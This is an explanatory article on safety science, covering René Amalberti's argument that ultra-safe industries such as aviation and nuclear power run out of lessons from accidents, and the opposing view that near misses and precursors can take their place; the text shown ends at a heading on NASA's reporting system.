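# Ultra-safe systems and the limits of learning from accidents

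## How industries learn from accidents, and what "ultra-safe" means

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen and how organisations prevent them. Hazardous industries such as aviation, railways and chemicals have learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. Investigators work out what went wrong, regulators and companies change equipment or training, and accidents of that type become rarer. An ultra-safe system has a record of about one catastrophic accident or fewer per million exposures, where an exposure is a unit of activity such as a flight or an anaesthetic. René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, has argued since 2001 that accidents are no longer a useful source of lessons once a system becomes that safe. Safety scientists disagree about what organisations could learn from instead.

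### The basic terms, applied to one flight

On 2 August 1985 Delta Air Lines Flight 191, a Lockheed L-1011 with 163 people aboard, crashed on its approach to Dallas/Fort Worth airport in Texas. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reconstructed the flight in its case study *Lockheed L-1011*. The aircraft had flown into a microburst, a narrow column of sinking air that spreads out in all directions when it reaches the ground. An aircraft crossing a microburst meets a headwind, then the downdraft, then a tailwind. At 1,000 feet the headwind pushed Flight 191's airspeed up to 173 knots, and the crew pulled the throttles back almost to idle to hold the planned 150. Then the headwind faded, the downdraft strengthened, and the aircraft lost 44 knots in ten seconds. It recovered for a moment, ran into violent vortices on the far side of the microburst, and hit a field about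 6,000 feet short of the runway, 47 seconds after the first gust. The crash killed 137 people, one of them a driver on the highway beside the airport.

An *accident* is an event that causes serious harm or loss, as this one did.

A *precursor* is an event or condition that forms part of a possible path to an accident. On Flight 191, the precursors included the storm cell over the approach path and the throttles being near idle when the headwind dropped. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines precursors broadly to include equipment failures, human errors and outside events such as earthquakes, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term only for events above a set level of severity.

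A *barrier* is a technical, procedural or human safeguard that stops an event from becoming an accident. Flight 191 had several, but none prevented the accident. The airline's pilots had to study wind shear (a sudden change of wind speed or direction over a short distance), but the rules did not require them to practise escaping from it. Wind sensors around the airport could not have produced a warning in time. The aircraft's weather radar, designed for avoiding storms en route, could not detect wind shear. The ground-proximity alarm first sounded at about 420 feet, when the aircraft was sinking at about 3,000 feet per minute.

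A *near miss* is an event that caused no serious harm but would have done so under slightly different circumstances. The FAA estimated that the crew needed to decide to abandon the landing before the aircraft sank below 800 feet. If they had done so and narrowly cleared the ground, the same storm would have caused a near miss. Near misses are one kind of precursor because they include some of the events that lead to an accident, but not the accident itself.

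An *incident* is a reportable departure from normal operation, whether or not it came close to an accident. If the captain had turned away at the first jump in airspeed and reported wind shear to the tower, the flight would have counted as an incident, though nobody aboard would have been in much danger. Much depends on what crews consider reportable. American Airlines Flight 351, which landed about two minutes before the crash, had met minor wind shear while circling back for its second approach, but its crew did not think it worth reporting. Other crews nearby saw lightning and even a funnel cloud but did not tell the tower.

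### The accident-learning loop

Industries learn from accidents in a four-step loop. An accident happens, investigators find its causes, the whole industry adopts a fix, and accidents of that type become rarer. American aviation had to go through this loop more than once for wind shear.

In June 1975 Eastern Air Lines Flight 66 hit the approach lights at Kennedy airport in New York during a thunderstorm, and 113 people died. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) describes what followed. Within two years the FAA had a first fix, a system of wind sensors on poles around the airport that alerted air traffic controllers. Research on this and similar crashes also led to the discovery of the microburst. Theodore Fujita, the meteorologist who proposed the idea, had to argue against colleagues who believed that downdrafts weakened before they reached the ground. A research project settled the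 dispute in the summer of 1982, when it detected about 99 microbursts within ten nautical miles of Denver's airport, according to *Joint Airport Weather Studies Project (JAWS Historical)*, a history by the US National Center for Atmospheric Research.

Flight 191 crashed three years later, at an airport that already had the sensors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, asked the FAA to ensure that every airline's manual prohibited operations near an airport when a thunderstorm was overhead or across the flight path. It was also concerned that crews were relying on cockpit guidance instruments whose makers had not allowed for wind shear. NASA joined the FAA in a seven-year research programme. *Wind Shear Accident Was Catalyst for Technology*, published by NASA, describes how the agency's pilots flew a Boeing 737 into about 70 microbursts to find out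 whether airborne sensors worked. In September 1988 the FAA issued a rule, *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment and Training Requirements*, which made warning and guidance equipment compulsory in airliners and training compulsory for crews. By 1997 the 45 US airports at highest risk had Doppler radar, which measures the speed of wind-driven rain and can detect microbursts.

*Summary of Windshear Accidents and Views About Prevention*, a paper from the period, reports that the NTSB had linked 13 accidents since 1970 to low-altitude wind shear. Seven were fatal, and 575 people died in all. Young, drawing on a 2022 meteorological paper, dates the last microburst accident in US commercial aviation to July 1994, when a DC-9 crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing 37 people. Aviation changed in many other ways over those years, so the decline in accidents alone does not prove that the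 fix worked. Better evidence comes from Denver on 11 July 1988, when four United Airlines flights in succession flew into microbursts on approach. Each crew broke off the landing, as pilots had by then learned to do, and later landed safely.

### What the loop depends on

Wind shear suited this way of learning unusually well. Accidents came often enough for investigators to see a pattern and for regulators to justify the cost of a remedy. The accidents were also similar, because a landing aircraft meets much the same sequence of winds in every microburst, so one kind of radar and one escape manoeuvre cover nearly all cases. Thirteen crashes with unrelated causes would have given the industry far less to act on.

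The system must also stay similar for long enough that the fix still matters when it arrives. For wind shear, 22 years separated the Kennedy crash from the full deployment of radar, but airliners in 1997 still landed in much the same way as in 1975. Other fields change faster. Amalberti (2016), in *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, estimated that an improvement in a complex system such as health care takes about ten years: two to see the problem, two to find local solutions, three to win official endorsement and three to spread through the profession. He also gave the half-life of knowledge, the time in which half of what practitioners know goes out of date, as 2.9 years for the software industry, 5.5 for health care, 13 for civil aviation and, with a question mark, 17 for nuclear power. If knowledge decays at a steady rate, roughly 40 per cent of what aviation knows goes out of date in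 ten years, against 70 per cent in health care and 90 per cent in software. The comparison is rough, because software fixes spread faster than medical ones. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive risk management in a dynamic society*, concluded more generally that where hazards change frequently, managers can no longer rely on responding to past accidents and incidents.

Learning from an accident also requires that someone is left who can act on it. After Flight 191, the investigators, the regulator and the airlines all remained. Such institutions may not survive even an accident of ordinary size. Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005) observed in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* that public anger after an accident in a very safe system sometimes destroys an industry. A disaster that wiped out the institutions responsible for investigating it, or the people the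 fix was meant to protect, would stop the learning process at its first step.

Some industries have never been able to rely on learning from accidents. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted hazards by how often accidents happen and how much harm each one does. For frequent, small accidents, such as injuries at work, companies can use statistics to manage safety. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) puts aircraft crashes, train collisions and hotel fires in a middle class, where systems become safer through design changes after the latest major accident. Nuclear meltdowns are in a separate class. Society tolerates them only if they are so rare that designers cannot wait for experience to guide them. Designers have to predict how an accident could happen and install several independent protections, all of which would have to fail together for it to occur.

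### Risk per exposure

Amalberti and colleagues compared the safety of activities as different as mountaineering and airline flight by the number of catastrophic events per unit of exposure. Civil aviation measures exposure in departures, military aviation in flight hours, and road safety in distance travelled.

How safe an airline appears can depend heavily on whether its accidents are counted per flight, per hour or per kilometre. An airline might have one fatal accident in a million flights, with an average flight of two hours and 1,500 kilometres. Its fatal accident rate would be 1 per million departures, 0.5 per million flight hours, or about 0.7 per billion kilometres. If the airline then moved to longer routes and the risk on each flight stayed the same, its rate per kilometre would still fall.

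Comparisons between industries are even easier to get wrong. The Conversation's *Planes, trains and automobiles* says road deaths have fallen since 1950 from about 100 to around five per billion vehicle kilometres. At the lower rate, a 20-kilometre drive carries about a one in ten million chance of a death. For scheduled airlines in 2025, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, reported 78 deaths per billion passengers, or about one in 13 million. The short drive and the flight therefore look almost equally safe per journey, but a 1,500-kilometre flight is roughly a hundred times safer per kilometre. Amalberti and colleagues warned against the cruder mistake of comparing a road rate per mile with an air rate per departure and concluding that the road is safer.

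### From very unsafe to ultra-safe

Each step on Amalberti and colleagues' scale is a power of ten, so 10⁻² means one catastrophe in a hundred exposures and 10⁻⁶ means one in a million.

| Risk per exposure | About one catastrophe in | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | Himalayan climbing; repair of complex heart defects in children |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | Surgery as a whole; small chemical firms and charter airlines |
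| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | Large chemical companies |
| 10⁻⁶ or lower | 1,000,000 or more | Scheduled flights; nuclear power; European railways; anaesthesia of healthy patients |

These figures are only orders of magnitude. The climbing figure is based on mountaineers who have reached more than three summits above 8,000 metres, whose risk of death exceeds 1 in 30. Spread over four summits, that is roughly 1 in 120 per summit. A nuclear plant makes no departures, so its place on the scale depends heavily on what the analyst chooses to count. Amalberti and colleagues acknowledged that some of their statistics came from large databases and others from local estimates, and said that they cared more about the ranking than about exact values. Safety also varies widely within each industry. Vincent and Amalberti (2016), in *Approaches to Safety*, estimated that the best and worst operators in the same industry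 differ by about a factor of ten, and cited airline accident rates ranging from 0.63 per million departures in Western countries to 7.41 in Africa.

The threshold for "ultra-safe" has changed. In his 2001 paper, Amalberti set it at 10⁻⁷, or one catastrophe in ten million. The 2005 paper puts the best industries at better than 10⁻⁶. For branches of medicine, it sets the threshold at better than 10⁻⁵, "possibly" 10⁻⁶.

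Vincent and Amalberti also used "ultra-safe" for a way of working in which an industry achieves its results largely by keeping its staff out of danger. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, for example, European airliners stayed on the ground. Firefighters and merchant crews cannot avoid danger this way. They work as high-reliability organisations, which manage danger daily through teamwork, expertise and alertness to anomalies. Amalberti treats this as a different model from the ultra-safe one. Deep-sea fishing skippers even seek out dangerous conditions, because the most profitable catch is there.

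### Scheduled aviation in 2025

ICAO's figures for 2025, published in July 2026, cover scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes of more than 5,700 kilograms. Airlines made 38 million such flights and had 85 accidents, or 2.2 per million departures. Four of the accidents were fatal, a rate of 0.11 per million, or one in about nine million flights. This is close to the stricter limit that Amalberti set in 2001. Deaths nevertheless rose from 296 to 387, of which 260 resulted from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June 2025. The Flight Safety Foundation noted in *Mixed Results* (2026) that investigators were still working on the case more than a year later.

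The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counts accidents by different rules. IATA (2026) reported 51 accidents in 2025, a rate of 1.32 per million flights. Eight were fatal. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four by ICAO's count but rose from seven to eight by IATA's. Whether numbers this small can measure safety at all is a separate statistical problem.

In 2025, ICAO recorded only one accident in which a working aircraft flew into the ground or an obstacle, and none in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was wrongly on an active runway. ICAO ranks both types among its highest priorities because they have killed so many people in the past. What can an industry learn from when it has almost no accidents to study?

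## Amalberti's view: very safe systems run out of lessons

Amalberti argued that such an industry learns little from its remaining accidents, and that it cannot make up for the lost lessons by doing more of what made it safe. He reached this view while working in aviation. After training as a doctor, he joined a French military laboratory in 1982 and began to study aircraft accidents. Until 1999 he headed safety and human factors at the Joint Aviation Authorities, the body that then drafted common European rules for airlines. According to *Errors and Failures* (Gilbert, Amalberti and colleagues, 2007), French research on technological risk had begun in the late 1970s, mostly with studies of major accidents.

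### The paradoxes of 2001

Amalberti's core argument, set out in his 2001 paper *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems*, is that the right safety measures depend on how safe a system already is. An industry with frequent accidents gains a great deal from standard procedures, checks on staff competence and incident reports. Once it nears one catastrophe in ten million exposures, it still needs these measures to stay that safe, but adding more of them brings almost no further gain. To improve again, it needs different kinds of measures.

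Adding more of the same measures can also do harm. Each new rule takes time to apply and leaves staff less freedom to deal with cases that its drafters did not foresee. In *Navigating Safety*, Amalberti (2013) compared the problem to treating influenza, where a treatment that suits a 20-year-old man may kill an elderly patient with several other illnesses.

Amalberti's most surprising claim was that a system needs some errors and small incidents to stay safe. He drew on research into how individuals work. According to the book, operators make several errors an hour but notice and correct most of them, so the number of errors is a poor guide to the risk of an accident. A fall in the share they catch is a better warning. People can therefore use their small errors to judge how well they are coping. Amalberti extended this to organisations by analogy, because the same models seemed to fit both,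 but an airline with very few incidents is not obviously in the same position as a pilot who makes no errors.

### Why the last accidents teach little

Investigators often use a model by the British psychologist James Reason, in which an organisation's defences are like slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The investigators find the holes and the organisation plugs them. In *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, a chapter of the same book, Amalberti (2013) objected that this method examines a system part by part, so it misses accidents in which no single part has failed.

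He expected very safe systems to have more accidents of this kind. The rules meant to prevent the accident would already be in place. Perhaps nobody would have made an identifiable error and nothing would have broken, but every component would have worn a little, until ordinary variation in working conditions pushed the whole system past its limits. Investigators of such an accident would find no single fault to correct. The same combination may also never recur, so a specific fix would prevent very little. Elvik and Voll (2014) restated the argument in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, writing that a very safe system has few accidents and that these have little in common. The 13 wind shear accidents, by contrast, closely resembled one another.

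Amalberti also argued that a very safe system helps to cause its own last accidents, because it has become too rigid and too dependent on procedures. One of his examples is the altitude-hold button on Boeing 737s of the late 1980s. Pressing it normally stopped the aircraft from climbing or descending. To meet regulators' strict requirements for automatic landing in poor visibility, the manufacturer disabled the button in the final phase of the approach, when an accidental press could have disturbed the landing. A pilot who wanted to hold altitude then had to disconnect the autopilot and two other controls, reconnect the autopilot and press the button. Some crews didn't know this, pressed the button, were surprised when nothing happened, and reacted wrongly. By Amalberti's account, several accidents and serious incidents followed before the manufacturer corrected the design.

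This example supports only half of the argument. A safety feature caused the accidents, but they were similar enough for the industry to find the fault and remove it. Amalberti did not count how many recent accidents in aviation or nuclear power fit his description, so the claim that such accidents are typical rests on his judgement and on cases like this one.

### Five barriers to becoming ultra-safe

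In 2005 Amalberti and colleagues asked why most industries stop improving well short of aviation's safety record. They compared aviation, nuclear power, chemicals, food, road transport and health care, looking for organisational traits that separate safer activities from the rest. They counted a trait as a barrier if every activity at or below a certain level of safety had it and no safer activity did. They found five barriers, which an industry meets roughly in order as it becomes safer.

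The least safe activities set no limit on performance. Himalayan climbers and surgeons who repair complex heart defects are highly skilled, and their accidents come from using that skill to attempt more difficult things rather than from incompetence.

The next barrier is the autonomy of people who pursue their own goals without considering others in the system. A surgeon running four hours late may finish the day's operations without a mistake, but the last patient returns to the ward around midnight, when fewer nurses are on duty.

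To become safer still, professionals have to stop working as craftsmen. Patients often choose their surgeon by name, but airlines have made their pilots interchangeable, so passengers neither know nor care who is flying. Most patients feel the same way about anaesthetists. Amalberti later claimed that no skilled trade has a catastrophe rate below one in 10,000 exposures.

The fourth barrier, overprotection, appears only in systems that are already safe. Accidents in these systems are so rare that each one leads to inquiries and lawsuits, and managers protect themselves by imposing rules on other people. In France, many patients caught HIV from blood transfusions in the 1980s, and the authorities responded with dozens of new controls. Transfusions now carry a much lower risk of infection. But donors lost confidence, the extra paperwork made giving blood more demanding, and many doctors used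 less blood. Severe anaemia, which had almost disappeared from France, came back.

The fifth barrier is the build-up of rules in a system that no longer has enough accidents to show which rules work. As accidents become rare, reports about them seem less relevant and people forget to file them. The remaining risk becomes hard to see. Regulators then make decisions without clear proof of benefit, and some of the new rules contradict old ones. Nobody knows which rules keep the system safe, so nobody dares to remove any. Eventually the rules become so hard to apply that pilots break more of them.

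Amalberti and colleagues drew their main evidence from the Joint Aviation Authorities, where Amalberti had worked. The organisation was producing more than 200 new policies, guidance documents and rules a year, while the worldwide accident rate of commercial aviation had stayed at about one in a million for years. French regulations on hospital fires had also been revised often, five times in eight years, with few data on whether they had prevented fires. Aircraft had also become more complex. Electronic systems that stop pilots from flying too fast or too slowly had contributed to several near misses and accidents because crews misunderstood the software. Amalberti and colleagues advised that medicine at this stage should simplify the system, remove rules that achieve nothing and give clinicians more freedom to decide.

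A flat accident rate does not prove that the new rules were useless. Traffic was growing and airlines were introducing new aircraft, so the rate might have risen without them. Amalberti allows for this in his 2001 paper, where he says that a very safe system needs its existing measures just to stay as safe as it is. Removing some rules would be a better test, but with an accident rate of one in a million, the effect would take many years to detect.

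Amalberti and his colleagues derived the five barriers by comparing industries whose accident rates differed by several powers of ten and looking for traits that matched the ranking. This method can show what safe industries have in common, but it cannot easily separate causes from circumstances. Climbing in the Himalayas, for example, would be dangerous under any rules. The limits attached to the barriers are also approximate. The 2005 paper put the risk of activities with no cap on performance at about one in 100, while the 2013 book gives one in 1,000 as the best they can hope for.

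### The life cycle of an industry

Amalberti related these barriers to the life cycle of technical systems. Drawing on the sociologist Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power, he argued that every large technical system emerges, matures and comes to an end, usually within 30 to 100 years or slightly more. Another technology then replaces it, because people still need what it provided.

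In the first phase, a few inventors develop the technology and safety is not a priority. Accidents are very likely, but Amalberti claimed that they generally kill the inventors and do limited harm to anyone else, because there are only a few prototypes. He gave no figures. The claim is plausible for early aircraft and balloons, whose inventors often flew them, but much less so for blood transfusion, another of his examples, because the people who died from incompatible blood were patients.

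A much longer period of improvement follows. Engineers and sales staff take over from the inventors, and accidents become rarer as the product gets better. The public tolerates the remaining accidents because it expects progress. Amalberti noted that scheduled airliners were more dangerous than the last Zeppelin airships for about 20 years after 1935. But airships disappeared after the *Hindenburg* disaster because their makers had found no substitute for flammable hydrogen, while aircraft were still improving quickly.

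In the final phase, progress slows and the public becomes much less forgiving. People assume an accident happened because someone put money or convenience before safety, where they once blamed the limits of knowledge. Safety spending then follows publicity. After a fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel killed 39 people in 1999, France spent about 50 million euros on a few Alpine tunnels where very few people had died in 20 years. According to Amalberti, this was more than the state spent on all road safety in the same period, when over 8,000 people a year were dying on French roads.

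Publicity can also make an industry less open about its problems. In August 2005, French television showed four airline accidents within about two weeks, including two charter flight accidents that killed everyone or nearly everyone aboard. The government published a list of charter airlines to avoid. Charter crews began following the rules strictly and telling passengers about technical faults, and several times the passengers refused to fly. Two years later, some of these airlines had gone back to disclosing as little as possible.

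At this point one widely publicised accident can end an industry if a replacement is ready. Amalberti therefore thought companies should prepare to survive an accident as well as prevent one. He cited Air France, which had five major accidents in 15 years and stayed in business, while some competitors with fewer accidents did not.

The life cycle is a way of arranging history and is not based on measurement. When a cycle begins and ends depends on what the historian counts as one system. Amalberti treated airships and airliners as separate cycles, for example, but put propeller aircraft and jets in the same one. He also predicted that a fully satellite-guided system would replace airliners with pilots in about 2030 to 2040. He expected substitutes to replace donated blood "very soon", but hospitals still depend on donors in 2026.

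### Controlled and managed safety

Amalberti divided a system's safety into two parts. *Controlled safety* comes from rules, prohibitions and outside supervision. *Managed safety* comes from the ability of skilled people to adapt to the situations they face. Fishing skippers rely almost entirely on managed safety, and airlines rely almost entirely on controlled safety. An industry that adds rules usually loses some managed safety, because its staff seldom face difficult situations and so get out of practice. Amalberti knew of no way to keep the full benefit of both.

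Aviation regulators faced this choice after two incidents with Airbus A310s in the mid-1990s. One aircraft rolled too far after taking off from Bucharest and crashed. Another got into an unexpected position while landing in Paris, and the crew recovered it with great difficulty and much luck. Both inquiries found that the pilots had too little training in flying by hand. By Amalberti's account, the regulators refused to bring that training back because they feared a return of the "heroes" who depart from procedure. They chose better warnings and more automation instead. He added that regulators regarded the successful landing of an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 as luck and saw no reason to change their policy.

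Regulators have since moved partly in the other direction. In November 2013 the FAA required US airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and other losses of control, and gave them until 2019 to comply. This weakens the claim that aviation is locked into its approach. Amalberti could reply that the new training is itself a standard procedure, taught to every pilot in the same way, and doesn't teach them to improvise.

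Another weakness of controlled safety is that it works only if people follow the rules. Amalberti used the term *migration*, an idea he took from Rasmussen, for the gradual drift of everyday practice away from them. A team that is short of staff or time skips a step, usually without any bad result. Output rises, the workers gain some free time or independence, and managers stop objecting, so the shortcut becomes normal. Amalberti estimated that such "illegal-normal" practice can affect 40 to 50 per cent of procedures in organisations under economic pressure.

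Migration makes it harder for an organisation to learn, because both managers and workers benefit from the shortcuts and neither has much reason to report them. The official risk map then describes work that nobody does. North Sea trawlers are supposed to avoid collisions by staying in their own fishing zones and using equipment that shows where other vessels are, but skippers often follow the fish outside the zones and switch the equipment off so that competitors cannot find them. Amalberti advised against responding with stricter rules, because they would widen the gap between the rules and the work. He preferred less ambitious rules that people can follow while meeting their targets, and open discussion among the skippers about what they do.

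### Three models of safety

Besides the ultra-safe and high-reliability ways of working, Amalberti distinguished a third, which he called resilient. Each suits a different kind of work.

| | Resilient | High-reliability | Ultra-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Himalayan climbing, sea fishing, air combat | Fire services, merchant shipping, operating theatres | Airlines, railways, nuclear power |
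| Attitude to danger | Staff seek it out, because their living depends on it | Staff accept it but do not seek it | The organisation keeps staff away from it |
| Main source of safety | Individual expertise | Teamwork and alertness | Rules and outside supervision |
| Use of past accidents | Learning from those who survived | Handling the same situation better | Never meeting the same situation again |
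| Catastrophes per exposure | 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | Fewer than 10⁻⁶ |

The models differ in how often people refuse a dangerous task, follow standard procedures or improvise. Amalberti estimated that in aviation, crews and controllers avoid or delay exposure to danger in 40 per cent of cases, follow standard procedures in 55 per cent and improvise in 2 to 5 per cent. In medicine, he estimated that people improvise in 55 per cent of cases. He named no source for these figures, but they illustrate why he thought aviation's methods would not transfer easily to hospitals.

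Amalberti claimed that an organisation can become about ten times safer without changing its model. His evidence was the gap between the best and worst operators, which he found among airlines and, at about the same size, in some other industries. Fatal accident rates in deep-sea fishing differ by a factor of four between French shipowners and by a factor of nine worldwide. Oil and gas extraction kills 130 workers per 100,000 in some African countries and 12 at the best wells. These comparisons give the worst operators a reason to expect large improvements, but they don't show that the best can become ten times safer, since nobody is far enough ahead of them to prove it. Part of the gap must also come from differences in national wealth, infrastructure and regulation.

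Amalberti also held that organisations cannot mix the models. Strict procedures might save lives in air combat, but they would make the job impossible. He tested the opposite case by imagining that, after the Fukushima disaster, every nuclear plant trained a few experts to improvise in situations nobody had ever seen. A plant might need them three times a century, and it would have to keep them away from the controls for the decades in between, in case they improvised when they should not. He concluded that the idea was not feasible.

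The claim is better treated as a warning than as a law, because Amalberti himself described air forces that follow the ultra-safe model in peacetime and the resilient one at war. Pilots miss opportunities in the first days of fighting because they are out of practice, and some bring risky habits home, but the same organisation does use both models. A whole industry can also change permanently, usually after a shock. Chemical companies moved towards the high-reliability model after the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy and the European directive that followed in 1982.

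Researchers also know much less about some models than others. Amalberti reviewed 2,072 articles published between 1990 and 2010 on models of safety. Of these, 1,547 dealt with nuclear power, aviation, chemicals, offshore work or construction. Only 42 were original studies of dangerous trades such as mining and fishing. He acknowledged that this bias leads to many errors when people generalise about safety, and it also limits his own comparisons.

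### The case against weak signals

If a very safe industry no longer learns much from accidents, it could instead look for weak signals, the minor or ambiguous signs of danger that its current risk model leaves out. Amalberti found this idea attractive but thought managers could not put it into practice.

Amalberti began by estimating how much of its risk an organisation can find by ordinary means. By his figures, a few days of guided discussion among experts identifies 50 to 60 per cent. A quick look at incident reports adds almost nothing, because they mostly confirm what the experts already know. Studying the same incidents in depth adds about 10 percentage points, and weeks or months of formal analysis add another 15 to 25. An organisation that does all of this perfectly may reach 90 to 95 per cent, but its map of the risks soon starts to go out of date. He cited no study for these percentages,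 and it is hard to see how anyone could measure them without already knowing the total risk.

The organisation then ranks the risks by frequency and severity. It protects itself against some and accepts others, either because they do little harm or because they are extremely unlikely. Weak signals come from the part that it has decided to leave out. Amalberti gave three reasons why it cannot simply go back and examine that part:

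- The risks that an organisation has chosen to manage form a finite list, but those it has left out have no limit. It would still have to choose which to examine, and it has no obvious basis for choosing.
- Standard accident models set these signals aside because each one is too rare or too minor to matter. To use them, analysts need models that detect when several minor events coincide. Few companies employ people who can build such models.
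- Monitoring weak signals would add an estimated 5 to 10 times the current cost of safety. This includes the work of analysis and the cost of protecting against many small risks, which would bring some projects to a halt.

No search of an unlimited set can be complete, but a partial search may still be worthwhile, just as doctors screen for a few diseases without testing for all of them. The cost estimate is even weaker. Amalberti attributed it to "a number of studies carried out in various places" but gave only one reference, and computers have made searching much cheaper. He noted that airlines already scanned the recordings of every flight for abnormal values, though he expected them to struggle to decide what to do with all the deviations they found.

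Amalberti still saw some value in weak signals, and thought they were most useful in the hands of whistle-blowers, who remind managers and the public how much the official models leave out. His book reprints a French industrial safety institute's list of leadership principles, which recommends detecting weak signals. For managers, he proposed the more modest step of recording every known risk that the safety plan omits and telling staff about it. Many hospitals, for example, assume in their risk maps that senior doctors always supervise trainees, although trainees are often alone at night and at weekends. The hospital may be unable to change this, but it can give trainees clear instructions on when to call for help.

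### Has safety levelled off?

Accident statistics are the most direct test of the claim that very safe systems stop improving. Amalberti ranked industries by fatal risk in his 2016 slides. He placed aviation, nuclear power and European railways at the safest end of the scale, at about one in a million, and wrote "No system beyond this point" next to them.

Aviation has improved on the one-in-a-million plateau of 2005. In 2025 it had about one fatal accident in nine million flights by ICAO's count, or one in five million by IATA's. The comparison is rough, because the 2005 figure is only an order of magnitude and a single year has very few fatal accidents. Still, a five- to tenfold improvement is too large to call a plateau. It fits better with Amalberti's other claim, that an industry can become about ten times safer within its existing model.

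Norwegian railways do not show a clear plateau either. Elvik and Voll found that the number of accidents per million train-kilometres fell by more than 80 per cent from 1962 to 2011. For most types of accident, the risk declined by 3 to 5 per cent a year. Fatal collisions, derailments and impacts with fixed objects fell from ten in the decade from 1967 to one in the decade from 2002. The overall accident rate rose again after 2007, but they thought that this could be a return to normal after a few unusually good years.

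A steady decline in risk can look like a plateau once accidents are rare. If risk falls by 4 per cent a year, it halves about every 17 years, however low it already is. A fall from 100 accidents to 50 is easy to see, but a fall from two to one could be chance. Some of the levelling off that Amalberti described may therefore be continued progress that is too small to notice.

These figures are consistent with his view that the last accidents teach little. An industry can keep getting safer without learning much from them, because earlier fixes, such as radar that detects wind shear, prevent accidents for decades and airlines replace old aircraft with better ones.

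## The view that near misses can take the place of accidents

Many safety researchers agree with Amalberti that a very safe industry has few accidents to study, but they think it can still learn from precursors, the smaller failures that can lead to accidents and are much more common. A combination of failures that destroys one aircraft may never recur, as Amalberti argued, but the individual failures do. Crews misunderstand instructions, valves stick and backup pumps fail to start on many days when nobody is hurt. An industry that collects such events and works out how they could combine might learn how its next accident could happen before it occurs.

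### Learning from one event, or from none

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations learn when they have very few events to learn from. One of their answers was to get more out of each event. The crash of Flight 191 is a single entry in accident statistics, but studying it as a story revealed weaknesses in training, equipment and reporting. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) gave similar advice and added that people with different expertise or cultural backgrounds will interpret the same event differently. A pilot reading the record of Flight 191 might first notice the throttle setting, while a meteorologist might first notice the shape of the storm. An organisation that combines their interpretations learns more than either person could alone.

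Whether a dangerous situation ends in an accident depends partly on luck. Suppose that two airliners pass 100 metres apart in cloud because a controller has misjudged their heights. The encounter would not appear in collision statistics, but an investigator could learn almost as much from it as from a collision. "Learning from Samples of One or Fewer", by March and colleagues, therefore treats near-events, and even imagined histories, as a kind of experience. The words "or fewer" refer to events that almost happened. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) borrowed the paper's term "small histories" for the parts of an accident that an organisation experiences in a near miss.

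A near miss can even be easier to investigate than an accident. A crash often destroys the evidence and kills the witnesses, and the survivors may say little for fear of being sued. After a near miss the equipment is usually intact and people talk more freely. The committee acknowledged that a written record of a near miss can increase a company's liability if an accident follows, so some companies prefer their staff to report near misses only by word of mouth.

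The committee also pointed out that near misses had preceded the Concorde crash near Paris, the Paddington train collision in London and an explosion at a Morton chemical plant in the United States. In each case, some of the events in the near misses were also part of the accident. These examples show that there can be warnings before an accident, but the committee chose them by looking back from accidents, so they do not show how many similar near misses were not followed by an accident.

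March and colleagues did not promise that their methods would work, and they warned that organisations have to balance two aims: agreeing on what an event means and getting its meaning right. Rerup and Zbaracki (2021) call these reliability and validity in *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*. Learning is reliable if people share a stable, public understanding of what happened, and valid if that understanding helps them to predict and control what happens next. A near miss makes both harder, because it is evidence of danger and of safety at once. When two aircraft come too close, one manager may conclude that they almost collided, and another that the safeguards worked.

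### "You can't use forensics"

In 2008 William McCabe, a member of a US aviation safety panel who had spent his career in business aviation, put the case for precursors more bluntly. He told the *New York Times* that "you can't use forensics", because there were too few accidents to analyse. He said an airline should instead ask its staff to "look for ugly" and reward those who report a possible precursor. The blog post *Looking For Ugly* quotes these remarks but wrongly describes the panel as congressional. Mary Peters, the US transportation secretary, had appointed it that May, after whistle-blowers accused the FAA of letting Southwest Airlines fly at least 117 aircraft in breach of the rules.

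The panel's own report, *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), makes the same argument at greater length. The panel calculated that deaths in accidents on US airlines fell from more than 1,300 per 100 million passengers soon after the Second World War to about 2.5 in the five years to 2007. Investigators and engineers had achieved much of this by finding patterns in accidents and removing their causes. But almost every accident was now unique, and the panel concluded that this approach had been "pushed to its limits". One of its examples was a regional jet that crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, after its crew tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft, but an unusual airport layout, construction work and human error had combined to mislead the crew.

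Inspectors cannot be present whenever circumstances combine in this way. The panel concluded that the authorities will hear of most precursors only if the people involved report them. It therefore wanted to keep the FAA's voluntary reporting schemes, even though one of them was central to the Southwest scandal. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of its Boeing 737s. An FAA official accepted the disclosure and let 46 of the aircraft stay in service while the airline inspected them. These aircraft made 1,451 flights over the next nine days, and five of the 46 turned out to have cracks.

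A regulator that wants information has to give up some of its power to punish, and a company can take advantage of this. The panel's answer was to apply the existing rules strictly. These exclude deliberate violations, problems the FAA has already found, and repeats of an earlier disclosure. They also require the company to prove it has fixed the cause. Nine other federal agencies, including the tax authority and the nuclear regulator, ran similar schemes.

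### NASA's reporting system

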